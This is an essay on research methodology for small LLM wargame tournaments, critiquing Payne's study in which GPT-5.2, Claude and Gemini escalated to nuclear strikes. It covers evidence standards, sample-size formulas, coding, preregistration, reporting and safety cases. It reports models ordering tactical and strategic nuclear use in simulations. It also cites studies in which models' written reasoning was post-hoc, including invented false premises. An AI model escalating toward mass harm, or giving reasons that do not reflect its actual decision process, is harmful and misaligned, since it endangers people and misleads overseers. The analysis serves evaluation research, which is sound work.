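One sound case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, as when Gemini ordered all-out nuclear war. To establish such a case, the researcher needs the full prompt and response, and has to rule out an accident and check that the software processed the order correctly. The researcher should also report the instructions, which in Gemini's game stated that success required nuclear action.

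One case can also disprove a claim that something never happens, or that only one model does it. Payne writes that only Gemini explicitly invoked the "rationality of irrationality", the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that a leader can gain by seeming reckless. But he also quotes GPT-5.2 reasoning that its own accidental escalation "provides a 'madman' window", because the opponent may now expect it to escalate unpredictably. GPT-5.2 doesn't use Schelling's phrase, but it applies the same idea, so Payne's claim can be true only of the wording.

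Tracing a single game turn by turn can show that a particular sequence of steps can lead to a particular outcome. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5, close to the five-point gap that ends a game. It reasoned that it couldn't win a purely conventional war. On turn 7 it threatened the other side's cities (850) while its opponent threatened only military forces (350), and it won. Under these rules, a side close to defeat can therefore win by escalating.

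To show that a behaviour recurs, a researcher needs several games that differ from one another. Payne describes four deadline games in which an opponent badly underestimated GPT-5.2's next move:

| Scenario and turn | Opponent | Opponent's forecast | GPT-5.2's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral rights, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | Full conventional assault (80) | Tactical nuclear strike (450) |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | Nuclear test (250) | Threat against cities (850) |
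| Overthrow, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical strikes (725) |
| Surprise attack, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | Threat against forces (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

These cases cover two opponents and all four deadline scenarios, so the mistake isn't specific to one opponent or scenario. Four repeats of the same game would have been weaker evidence of this.

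These four games don't show that the mistake is typical, because Payne picked them from GPT-5.2's eight deadline games to illustrate a point. Across the whole tournament, 6% of Claude's forecasts and 8% of Gemini's were at least 200 points too low, so errors as large as those in the table were unusual.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a simulated survival economy five times. They saw agents donate energy to revive others, sometimes sacrificing their own survival. They present the recurring patterns as hypotheses for future research.

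### Whether a model counts as one subject

The psychologists Smith and Little (2018) defend small samples for a different reason. In *Small is beautiful*, they argue that many observations of a few people can be more informative than a few observations of many. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered how memory fades over time by testing only himself, and vision researchers still publish results from two or three observers. In these designs, each subject is a complete experiment and each additional subject is a replication. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes the same logic in its review of research on animal minds. According to *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions*, single-case studies of health treatments usually have around six participants.

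Smith and Little simulated an experiment with four participants and 400 trials per condition. When they analysed each participant separately, they detected a real effect more than 90% of the time. When they analysed the group average, they detected it about as often if all four participants had the effect, but only about 30% of the time if any of them lacked it.

Averaging over AI models can hide differences between them. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2's actions had a mean score of 78 without a deadline and 200 with one. Claude's mean rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The average rise across the three models is about 43 points, which doesn't describe any of them. It is more accurate to treat each model as a separate experiment and report one large change and two very small ones.

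In some ways a model is a better subject than a person, because a fixed version with fixed settings is the same system in every game and starts each one without practice, fatigue or memory of the last. Smith and Little point out that their approach works only if one trial doesn't strongly affect the next. This holds for separate games but not for turns within a game.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on details that would hardly affect a person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) argues that a language model is neither an individual participant nor a population. It cites an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' moral preferences. Providers can also change a model between sessions without announcing it. The subject of an experiment is therefore a particular model version with a particular prompt. In Payne's games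 the prompt includes a leader's personality, so the subject might be "Gemini playing Premier Beta" rather than Gemini in general.

Even if each model counts as a subject, Payne's tournament has too few trials to be the kind of small-sample design Smith and Little defend. Each model filled 14 seats, spread over several scenarios, while Smith and Little's simulated participants had 400 trials in every condition. Vision researchers also measure physical quantities such as contrast and duration, whereas Payne assigned the numbers on the escalation ladder. The study that gave nine models the same scripted decision 30 times per condition comes closer to the design Smith and Little defend. They criticise research that demonstrates a phenomenon without examining the process behind it, so their argument gives little support to a collection of surprising transcripts.

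### GPT-5.2's strike on turn 19

The overthrow game in the table above is a good test of what a transcript can prove. Payne calls its scenario Regime Survival. These were GPT-5.2's last three turns:

| Turn | Announced | Ordered | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

The evidence is strongest for what GPT-5.2 chose, an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", which means several tactical nuclear strikes and a threat of strategic ones. Its announcement and reasoning both fit that order and not the all-out war that followed, and it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". The case proves that GPT-5.2 can order multiple nuclear strikes when told in its prompt that its government's survival is at stake.

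The transcript also shows the reasons GPT-5.2 gave. It wrote that it was behind on territory, that it had to use turn 19 to prepare for turn 20, and that it expected Gemini to launch a larger nuclear attack. It also mentioned the danger of a coup, which is in the scenario's text. The deadline was one of several stated reasons, and a single game can't show which of them mattered most, or whether any did.

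Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for not following through on its threats, then exploited it to strike when its opponent least expected it. The strike did surprise Gemini, which had dismissed the nuclear warnings as a bluff, but the passages Payne quotes from GPT-5.2's reasoning about it give no reason to think GPT-5.2 planned this. None of them mentions its reputation or an intention to surprise Gemini. GPT-5.2 called the strike a "matching move" against an attack it expected. It also announced exactly what it ordered, although Gemini couldn't see the announcement until the turn was over. Payne acknowledges elsewhere that the pattern may not have been intentional.

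GPT-5.2's choice is better evidence about the model than the outcome is. An order at this level has at most a 15% chance of an accident, and only the largest accident the rules allow could have escalated it this far, so the same order would usually have remained a tactical campaign. The accident also may not have affected who won. In Payne's description of a turn, the software calculates territory before it checks for accidents. If the code follows that sequence, GPT-5.2 would have gained the same territory without the accident.

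### Selected quotations and patterns found afterwards

Payne's paper quotes around 70 passages, which together make up less than 1% of the 780,000 words the models produced. Readers can't tell from the quotations alone whether the rest of the text is similar.

Readers can't always rely on the context given for a quotation. Payne quotes one passage as an example of Gemini treating unpredictability as a strategy, but according to its footnote, the passage comes from a game Claude played against itself. Another quotation is from a standoff game with a deadline that Claude supposedly won against GPT-5.2, but in the results table GPT-5.2 won every deadline game between the two.

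The misplaced Claude quotation suggests another explanation for Gemini's label, "The Madman". Claude was playing Premier Beta, whose briefing describes him as "unpredictable" and his decision style as "intuitive with bravado". The same words appear in Gemini's descriptions of itself when it played Beta, so at least some of the madman language may come from the briefing. The paper quotes Gemini as writing that its decisions reflect the needs of "State Beta". Payne's article for general readers has "my state" in the same quotation, which removes the clue that Gemini was playing an unpredictable character.

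The briefing doesn't explain everything, because Gemini also wrote about exploiting a "madman" image in a game against Beta, when it must have been playing the cautious President Alpha. Payne reports that Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and 0% for GPT-5.2. He says that each model's style persisted whichever side it played, but he doesn't break these figures down by side.

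Payne applied labels such as "madman" and "calculating hawk" after seeing the results, and an interpretation made afterwards can fit almost any sequence of moves. On turn 17 of the overthrow game, GPT-5.2 did what it announced, which Payne says built trust. On turn 18 it did much less than it announced, which he treats as part of a pattern of restraint. His interpretation then treats both moves as preparation for the surprise on turn 19. If honest and misleading announcements both count as support, it is hard to say what GPT-5.2 could have done on those turns to contradict the interpretation.

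The number of possible comparisons adds to the problem. Payne recorded 90 items of data per turn, covering both sides. Comparing each of the three pairs of models on just 40 measures would give 120 comparisons, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if the models were identical. Lin warns that cheap data from language models make it especially easy to search for significant results.

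A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The change in GPT-5.2's tactical nuclear use under deadlines (p = 0.003) would pass this test if there were no more than 16 comparisons. That result is more reliable than most because the deadlines were part of the tournament's design.

Some patterns involve too few models to test. Payne cites the link between accurate forecasting and winning as evidence that the models' reasoning informed their decisions. Claude ranked first in both forecasting accuracy and games won, GPT-5.2 second and Gemini third. But two random rankings of three models would be identical one time in six.

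### Whether the stated reasons drove the action

Even a representative quotation may not reveal why a model acted, because a model can write a plausible reason for a choice that had another cause. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne's earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, by contrast describes the written rationale as "the decision-making process made visible". It argues that a model writes its rationale and its move as one continuous text, so the rationale shapes the move. The study also found that models cooperated less when their rationales discussed what the opponent was thinking. But a tendency to defect that existed before the model wrote anything could have produced both the rationale and the move.

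Some recent experiments have found that a model can form a decision before it writes out its reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In some cases, the probe could predict whether the model would use a software tool before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the internal activity changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reported a similar experiment with models answering questions. When the experimenters pushed models towards a wrong answer, some invented false premises to support it, and others gave reasons that didn't lead to it.

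Other evidence suggests that the reasoning matters. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe could barely predict a model's decision during the first three quarters of its reasoning. It scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.976 only at the end. The decision seems to have formed late, although the probe's final score may partly come from detecting a conclusion the model had already written down. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) suggests that models playing repeated games form beliefs about their situation and use them to choose their moves.

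Models don't always act on such beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often had useful information about a game but used it unreliably when choosing an action. For GPT-5.4 mini, this gap largely closed in games with two possible actions but reopened with three, and Payne's game offers 30. Earlier research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that how faithfully written reasoning reflects a model's actual process depends on the model and the task, so none of these results can show whether the reasoning written in Payne's game reflects how the models chose their actions.

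Payne discusses the problem and designed the simulation partly to address it. The prompt for each decision includes the model's earlier reflection and forecast, so these can influence what it chooses. It is less clear that the model's explanation of its action influences the choice. Payne's description of the final response lists the action first, then the statement reconciling it with the forecast, then the private rationale. If the models wrote in that order, GPT-5.2 explained its turn 19 strike after choosing it. Requiring a model to reconcile its action with its forecast also encourages it to write reasons that fit, so a good fit is weaker evidence that those reasons led to the action.

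Outside researchers can't examine GPT-5.2's internal activity, but they can change the text it reads. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work that cut short a model's reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. Payne's design would allow a similar test on turn 19. A researcher could rerun GPT-5.2's decision many times with the original forecast and many times with a forecast that Gemini will hold back. If GPT-5.2 ordered far fewer strikes in the second set, the forecast must have influenced its choice.

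### Coding the transcripts

Close reading is more reliable when researchers write a coding scheme before they read, which is a list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. One category might be "describes its own unpredictability as an advantage", with a rule on whether repeating the briefing's words counts. Payne reports some figures of this kind, such as explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, but he doesn't publish the rules behind them, so others can't repeat the count.

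Two people should then code the same passages independently, without knowing which model wrote them or how the game ended. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two coders who rarely use a category will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 passages. Both apply the category to 15, only the first applies it to five, only the second applies it to ten, and neither applies it to the other 70. They agree on 85% of passages. The first coder uses the category for 20% of passages and the second for 25%, so they would agree by chance on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.57, a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. A score like that usually means that the coders need clearer rules.

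Coding all of Payne's transcripts would be feasible, since one person reading 250 words a minute could get through them in about 52 hours. A language model could do some of the work. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to find moments in human games where players' stated reasons differed from their decisions. Lin notes that a model used this way needs checks on its accuracy and on whether rewording its instructions changes the results.

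Researchers should also look for cases that contradict a pattern and report them beside the ones that fit. For the claim that GPT-5.2 deliberately builds a reputation for restraint before it strikes, contrary cases would include deadline games in which it escalated early or gave its opponent clear reason to expect an attack.

The games that suggested a pattern can't provide an independent test of it, so the last step is to play new ones. If "madman" describes Gemini and not just Premier Beta, Gemini should write more often than the other models about using unpredictability when all of them play President Alpha. Researchers could record that prediction, play the games and code the transcripts blind. They could also give Premier Beta a cautious personality in some of the games, to measure how much of the behaviour comes from his briefing.

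## How to design and report a small tournament

The number of new games needed to confirm a pattern depends on the question, and researchers can work it out before they play any. The numbers below are for independent games, so researchers can't reach them by playing longer games or counting every turn.

### How many games each question needs

To estimate a single rate, a researcher first chooses an acceptable margin of error, m. The number of games, n, follows from the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning:

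n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

The true rate p is unknown in advance, but the number of games needed is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, so planning for 50% is safe. A margin of error of 5 percentage points then requires about 385 games, and a margin of 10 points requires about 96.

To compare two models with true rates p₁ and p₂, each model needs this many seats:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

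The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For the rates of 86% and 64% that Payne observed for Claude and GPT-5.2, the formula gives 57 games per model, while Payne had 14. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 60, and Fisher's exact test needs nearly 70 because it is conservative.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once, a tournament needs n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) games, where p is the probability that the behaviour occurs in any one game. This formula is the earlier equation for a run of zeros, solved for n.

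| Aim | Independent observations needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 50% within 10 points | About 96 games |
| Estimate a rate near 50% within 5 points | About 385 games |
| Tell 86% from 64% with 80% power | About 60 seats per model |
| Tell 80% from 70% with 80% power | About 290 seats per model |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% behaviour at least once | 59 games |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once | About 300 games |

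Seeing a behaviour once in 300 games proves that it can happen but says little about how often, since the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.8%.

Samples of this size are affordable for a simulation like Payne's. With his mix of pairings, 60 seats per model would take 90 games. If the estimate of $26 to $29 in fees for his 21 games is right, 90 games would cost a little over $100 and 385 games about $500.

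For results measured on a scale, such as the escalation scores of Rivera and colleagues, each group needs about 16 × (SD/d)² runs, where SD is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 44 runs per group.

The standard deviation usually has to come from a pilot, a small trial before the main experiment. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) used one in *Model Capacity Frontier*, which simulated about 12,000 people leaving a university ceremony in a stadium. A conventional crowd model took little computing, so they ran it three times on each of 512 configurations (combinations of settings such as walking speed). The versions in which a language model chose where people went took much more, so they used a sample-size calculation based on the pilot and ran 16 configurations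 once each.

Sixteen runs were enough to show some effects because each was paired with a run of the conventional model using the same settings. The language model made the direction of the crowd's movement more realistic in 15 of the 16 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. It made people's positions less realistic in 12 of the 16, which is much weaker evidence (p = 0.08). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that one run per configuration can't separate the language model's randomness from the effect of the settings. They also warn that the configurations that look best have partly been lucky, and that this bias grows as the number of repeats falls. The same bias affects the winner of a small tournament.

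A pilot can itself be too small to reliably estimate how many runs are needed. After five pilot runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it could be from a third of the calculated number to eight times that number.

Running more simulations doesn't always make a comparison with real data much more precise. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compared 30 simulated months of forum activity with 30 real months and published a power analysis alongside the results. By the standard formula, comparing 30 months with 30 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations at the 5% level, or 0.9 at the stricter 1% level. Readers need a figure like this to interpret a result of "no difference". The 99% interval for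 the average number of users was 595 to 625 in the simulation but 505 to 677 on the real forum. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore came from the real data, and further simulations would add little.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher has the budget for 252 games, twelve times as many as Payne ran, with the same three models. The three models form three pairings, and each pairing should be played with each model as Alpha, because Alpha is always the aggressor. That makes six arrangements, and having each model also play itself brings the total to nine. If every arrangement plays every scenario equally often, no model gets an easier set of opponents or crises.

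The remaining choice is between more scenarios and more repeats. The table uses the same assumptions about differences between scenarios as the earlier calculation for seven and 21 scenarios:

| Scenarios | Repeats of each arrangement | Games per scenario | Standard error for crises in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 36 | 9.8 points |
| 14 | 2 | 18 | 7.1 points |
| 28 | 1 | 9 | 5.3 points |

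Using 28 scenarios is best for estimating an average over many kinds of crisis. Using 14 scenarios with two repeats would be a reasonable compromise for finding out which crises are dangerous, although 18 games still give only a rough rate for each scenario.

The researcher could also use the repeats to test the effect of a deadline, by playing each of the 14 stories once with a deadline and once without, instead of twice in the same form. Every game would then count towards both the comparison of models and the comparison of deadlines. There would be 126 games with a deadline and 126 without, enough to detect a difference of about 18 points, and both sets would use the same stories.

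Equal numbers of games for each matchup aren't always right. A government worried that two rivals might buy the same company's model should give self-play more weight. One that expects its opponent to use a different model could drop self-play and use that third of the seats for more games between different models.

League and Dawson would start with their test of one model in one scenario, then vary the historical scenario, and only afterwards test other models. This order suits their question, what causes escalation, because it holds everything else fixed. Until the later stages, though, the answer would apply only to one model in one crisis.

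Their reason for testing historical scenarios is also a good argument against using every game as a repeat. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever happened earlier in the game. More repeats would have produced a rate of 100% with a very narrow interval, but the model was probably reproducing the historical record. A few games with an altered past are a much better way to discover this. Jensen and colleagues similarly used some of their runs to vary the order of the answers and the framing of each crisis, because earlier studies had found that such changes can shift a model's answers.

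### When to stop early

Checking results as they come in and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives. If two models behave identically and a researcher tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, at least one test will be significant about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test.

A researcher who may want to stop early can schedule checks of the results in advance. With five planned checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The experiment then needs somewhat more games if it runs to the end.

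Researchers can also stop for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a software fault or an exhausted budget. If they only want to show that a model can do something, such as order a nuclear strike, they can stop at the first sound case, even though that decision depends on the results.

But researchers who stop at that point can't reliably estimate a rate from the games they played. Suppose a model strikes in 10% of games, and many researchers each play until they see a strike, then report one divided by the number of games as the strike rate. Some would see a strike in the first game and report 100%. The average across all the researchers would be 26%, more than double the true rate.

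### Fixing the verdict in advance

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, measures and tests before collecting the data. This makes it much harder to present the most striking of many comparisons as the one the experiment was designed to test.

Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, simulated an office of 100 language-model employees, one of whom secretly works against the organisation. Before the main runs, Ferrel wrote a plan that fixed five experimental conditions, five hypotheses and the statistical test for each. The plan also stated which runs would count as valid, when to stop, and how small a difference would count as no difference. Ferrel then computed a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A hash shows that a document hasn't changed since someone recorded the code, but not when that was, so researchers should also deposit the plan with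 a public registry that records the date.

Each condition had 20 runs, and 95 of the 100 runs were valid under the rules. Ferrel lists six departures from the plan. The result for one central prediction clearly went in the opposite direction. A check of whether messages spread among the agents as they do in a real company also failed, missing its limit by a factor of five. Ferrel reports both and doesn't claim that the results apply to real organisations. Without the written plan, it would have been easy to describe the reversed result as expected and leave out the failed check.

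For a wargame, the plan could give a verdict for every possible result. Take the comparison of 126 games with a deadline and 126 without, and suppose the researcher regards differences of up to 10 points as unimportant:

| 95% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 | The deadline increases nuclear use in these games |
| Entirely below 0 | The deadline reduces nuclear use in these games |
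| Includes 0 and lies entirely between −10 and +10 | No important difference |
| Anything else | Undecided |

Writing the table before playing can expose a flaw in the design. With 126 games on each side and rates near 75%, the interval extends about 11 points in each direction. It can't fit between −10 and +10, so the result could never be "no important difference", even if the deadline had no effect. About 400 games on each side would give an 80% chance of that result if the true rates were equal.

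### What to report

A report should give counts before percentages. A reader who sees "20 of 21" knows how small the sample is and can calculate a confidence interval, while "95%" could equally describe 950 games out of 1,000. Counts also expose errors, such as a percentage that no whole number of games could produce.

A report should state the unit and the threshold in the same sentence as the count. King's College London wrote that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, while Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reported that at least one tactical nuclear weapon "was deployed" in 95% of simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". A reader could take this last phrase to mean 95% of decisions, but the models reached the tactical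 threshold in only 5% to 10% of decisions.

Every rate needs an interval, including rates of 0% and 100%, where readers are most likely to assume certainty. Arawjo prefers intervals to standard errors because a standard error can lead readers to imagine a symmetric bell curve. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, which is common even though simulations show they are unreliable at that size. Under guidelines proposed by the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, reports should also include confidence intervals, but Arawjo notes that such guidance seldom covers which method to use with little data.

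Researchers should record in separate columns what each model ordered and what the software carried out. Otherwise accidents count as the models' choices. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises a rule of Payne's that counted them this way.

A table of results by pairing and scenario lets readers recalculate the total for the mix that interests them. It also shows when one pairing or type of scenario accounts for most of an effect. With few games per cell, the table should contain counts but no rankings.

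Readers also need to know which findings the researcher set out to test and which turned up in the data. The forum study labels its comparisons of writing style as exploratory and runs no significance tests on them. An exploratory finding should carry that label wherever it appears, including in the abstract, because few reporters will look for the label in the closing pages.

If a language model scored the games or coded the transcripts, its mistakes can create a false finding. Arawjo shows that this can happen even when the model's scores agree closely with human ones, and recommends prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, people score a random sample of the material, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its overall result. For example, a model might find threats in 40% of 2,000 passages. If people code a random 100 of those passages and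 find threats in 35, where the model found them in 45, the model overcounts by 10 percentage points and the corrected rate is 30%. The uncertainty now depends mainly on the 100 passages coded by hand, so the report should also give the size of that sample.

Finally, the report should include the exact model versions, prompts, settings and code so that others can repeat the experiment, and the failed runs so that they can judge the sample. In an invented example, a researcher starts 26 games, discards five that stalled and reports nuclear use in 20 of the remaining 21, or 95%. If games tend to stall when both sides hold back, the five discarded games may all have involved no nuclear use, and the rate would then be 20 of 26, or 77%. Researchers should therefore set the rules for excluding runs before they see the results.

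### The 95% headline rewritten

With these rules, the abstract of Payne's paper could give his main result like this:

> GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and themselves, using seven scenarios in which territory decided the winner. In 20 of the 21 games (95%; 95% confidence interval 76% to 99.9%), at least one side reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use. This threshold also covers threats against cities and accidental escalation.

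It is a long sentence, but a specialist could use it without looking up what the percentage counts. The row in the results table would add the breakdown:

| Highest rung reached by either side | All games | 95% interval | Different models | Self-play | No deadline | Deadline | By choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical use (450) or above | 20 of 21 | 76% to 99.9% | 18 of 18 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 9 | 12 of 12 | Not reported |

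The last cell shows that some of the 20 might have depended on an accident, and anyone with the published data could fill in that cell.

A press release has less room, but it can still avoid the main misunderstandings:

> In 20 of 21 simulated crises, at least one of the two AI players used nuclear weapons or threatened the other side's cities, in a game whose rules rewarded escalation.

This version doesn't mention people, because none played. Payne's tournament can't support the comparison in a New York Post headline that described the models as "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", although AI Frontiers calls the headline accurate. This version also doesn't predict what AI would do in a real crisis. A claim should cover only the set-up that produced it, because changing the rules, scenarios or models can change the rate.

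### Stress tests and safety cases

Even a large and carefully reported tournament may be a poor basis for a government's decision. Matlin argues that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is auditable if outsiders can check it. Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test models that might influence decisions.

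The argument rests on five ways such games can fail, and running more games wouldn't fix most of them. One is opaque adjudication, where nobody can tell why the model acting as referee decided that an attack succeeded. Another is "decision laundering", which would include using a game to present a choice someone had already made as an independent finding. The others are players losing their assigned roles, referees adding escalation of their own, and a failure of strategic imagination. France's inevitable invasion of Russia looks like an example of the last.

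*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a safety-case template for systems of several interacting models. It covers the hazard, the claims about safety, the evidence, reasons the argument might be wrong, and what to monitor after deployment. The system passes only if its failure rates in tests stay below limits set beforehand, and any change to the model, prompt, rules or resources requires a new round of tests. The same test procedure can be used in a new setting, but the failure rates have to be measured again there.

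A model that advises officials in a crisis might recommend a nuclear strike when other options remain. To be 95% confident that it would do so in no more than 1% of crises, testers would need about 300 independent test crises with no such recommendation. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. The test crises would also have to resemble the ones the officials might face, which is harder to establish than the number of tests.

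A stress test needs far fewer games, since a single unprovoked strike counts against a model. Small tournaments are therefore much better at finding reasons to distrust a model than reasons to trust it.

This difference affects how strictly Matlin's rule should apply. In a policy brief on escalation risks, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, advises policymakers to be cautious about proposals to use language models in military and foreign-policy decisions. Read literally, Matlin's rule would forbid using wargame results for that advice without a safety case, even though the advice needs only evidence that models can escalate dangerously, which a stress test can provide. Choosing Claude over GPT-5.2 as a crisis adviser because of their rates in Payne's tournament would be much harder to defend, because it would require accurate rates and a reason to expect them to hold outside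 the game.

### Would strict rules stop cheap experiments?

One objection is that these requirements would discourage the quick, inexpensive experiments that produce new ideas. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, yet those runs raised the question of whether objectives cause escalation. A rule that every comparison needs 60 games per side might have kept that question from reaching readers.

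Games can also be worth running without trying to estimate a rate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI simulations are valuable for mapping possible routes to escalation, not for predicting outcomes. It points out that nuclear theory already relies on a few historical crises and limited wargames. Panda and Reddie make a similar case for small human games in their War on the Rocks essay.

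The objection is convincing against a minimum sample size for publication, but much less so against the reporting rules. Naming the unit, giving counts and separating orders from accidents require no extra games. An interval takes seconds to calculate and is especially useful when the sample is tiny. Three nuclear games out of three have an interval of 29% to 100%, so readers can see that the result is a lead to follow up. Arawjo's cut-off of 15 observations is a sensible default for software, but applying it to publications would leave readers with "three out of three" and no interval.

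Preregistration takes more time, and it would be an unnecessary nuisance for a researcher who is still deciding what to measure. It also doesn't prevent surprises later, as Ferrel's reversed prediction shows.

The more serious risk is that researchers will use the label "exploratory" to excuse any claim. A researcher could call the work exploratory on the last page and still describe one model as a "madman" in the abstract. Exploratory studies can report what happened and suggest explanations, but they should leave rates, rankings and statements about a model's character to studies large enough to support them.

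Researchers can also split the budget between exploration and testing. With money for 111 games, they could play 21 freely, changing the rules and reading the transcripts, then write down the most interesting prediction and test it in 90 new games. They should exclude the first 21 from the test, because those games suggested the prediction.
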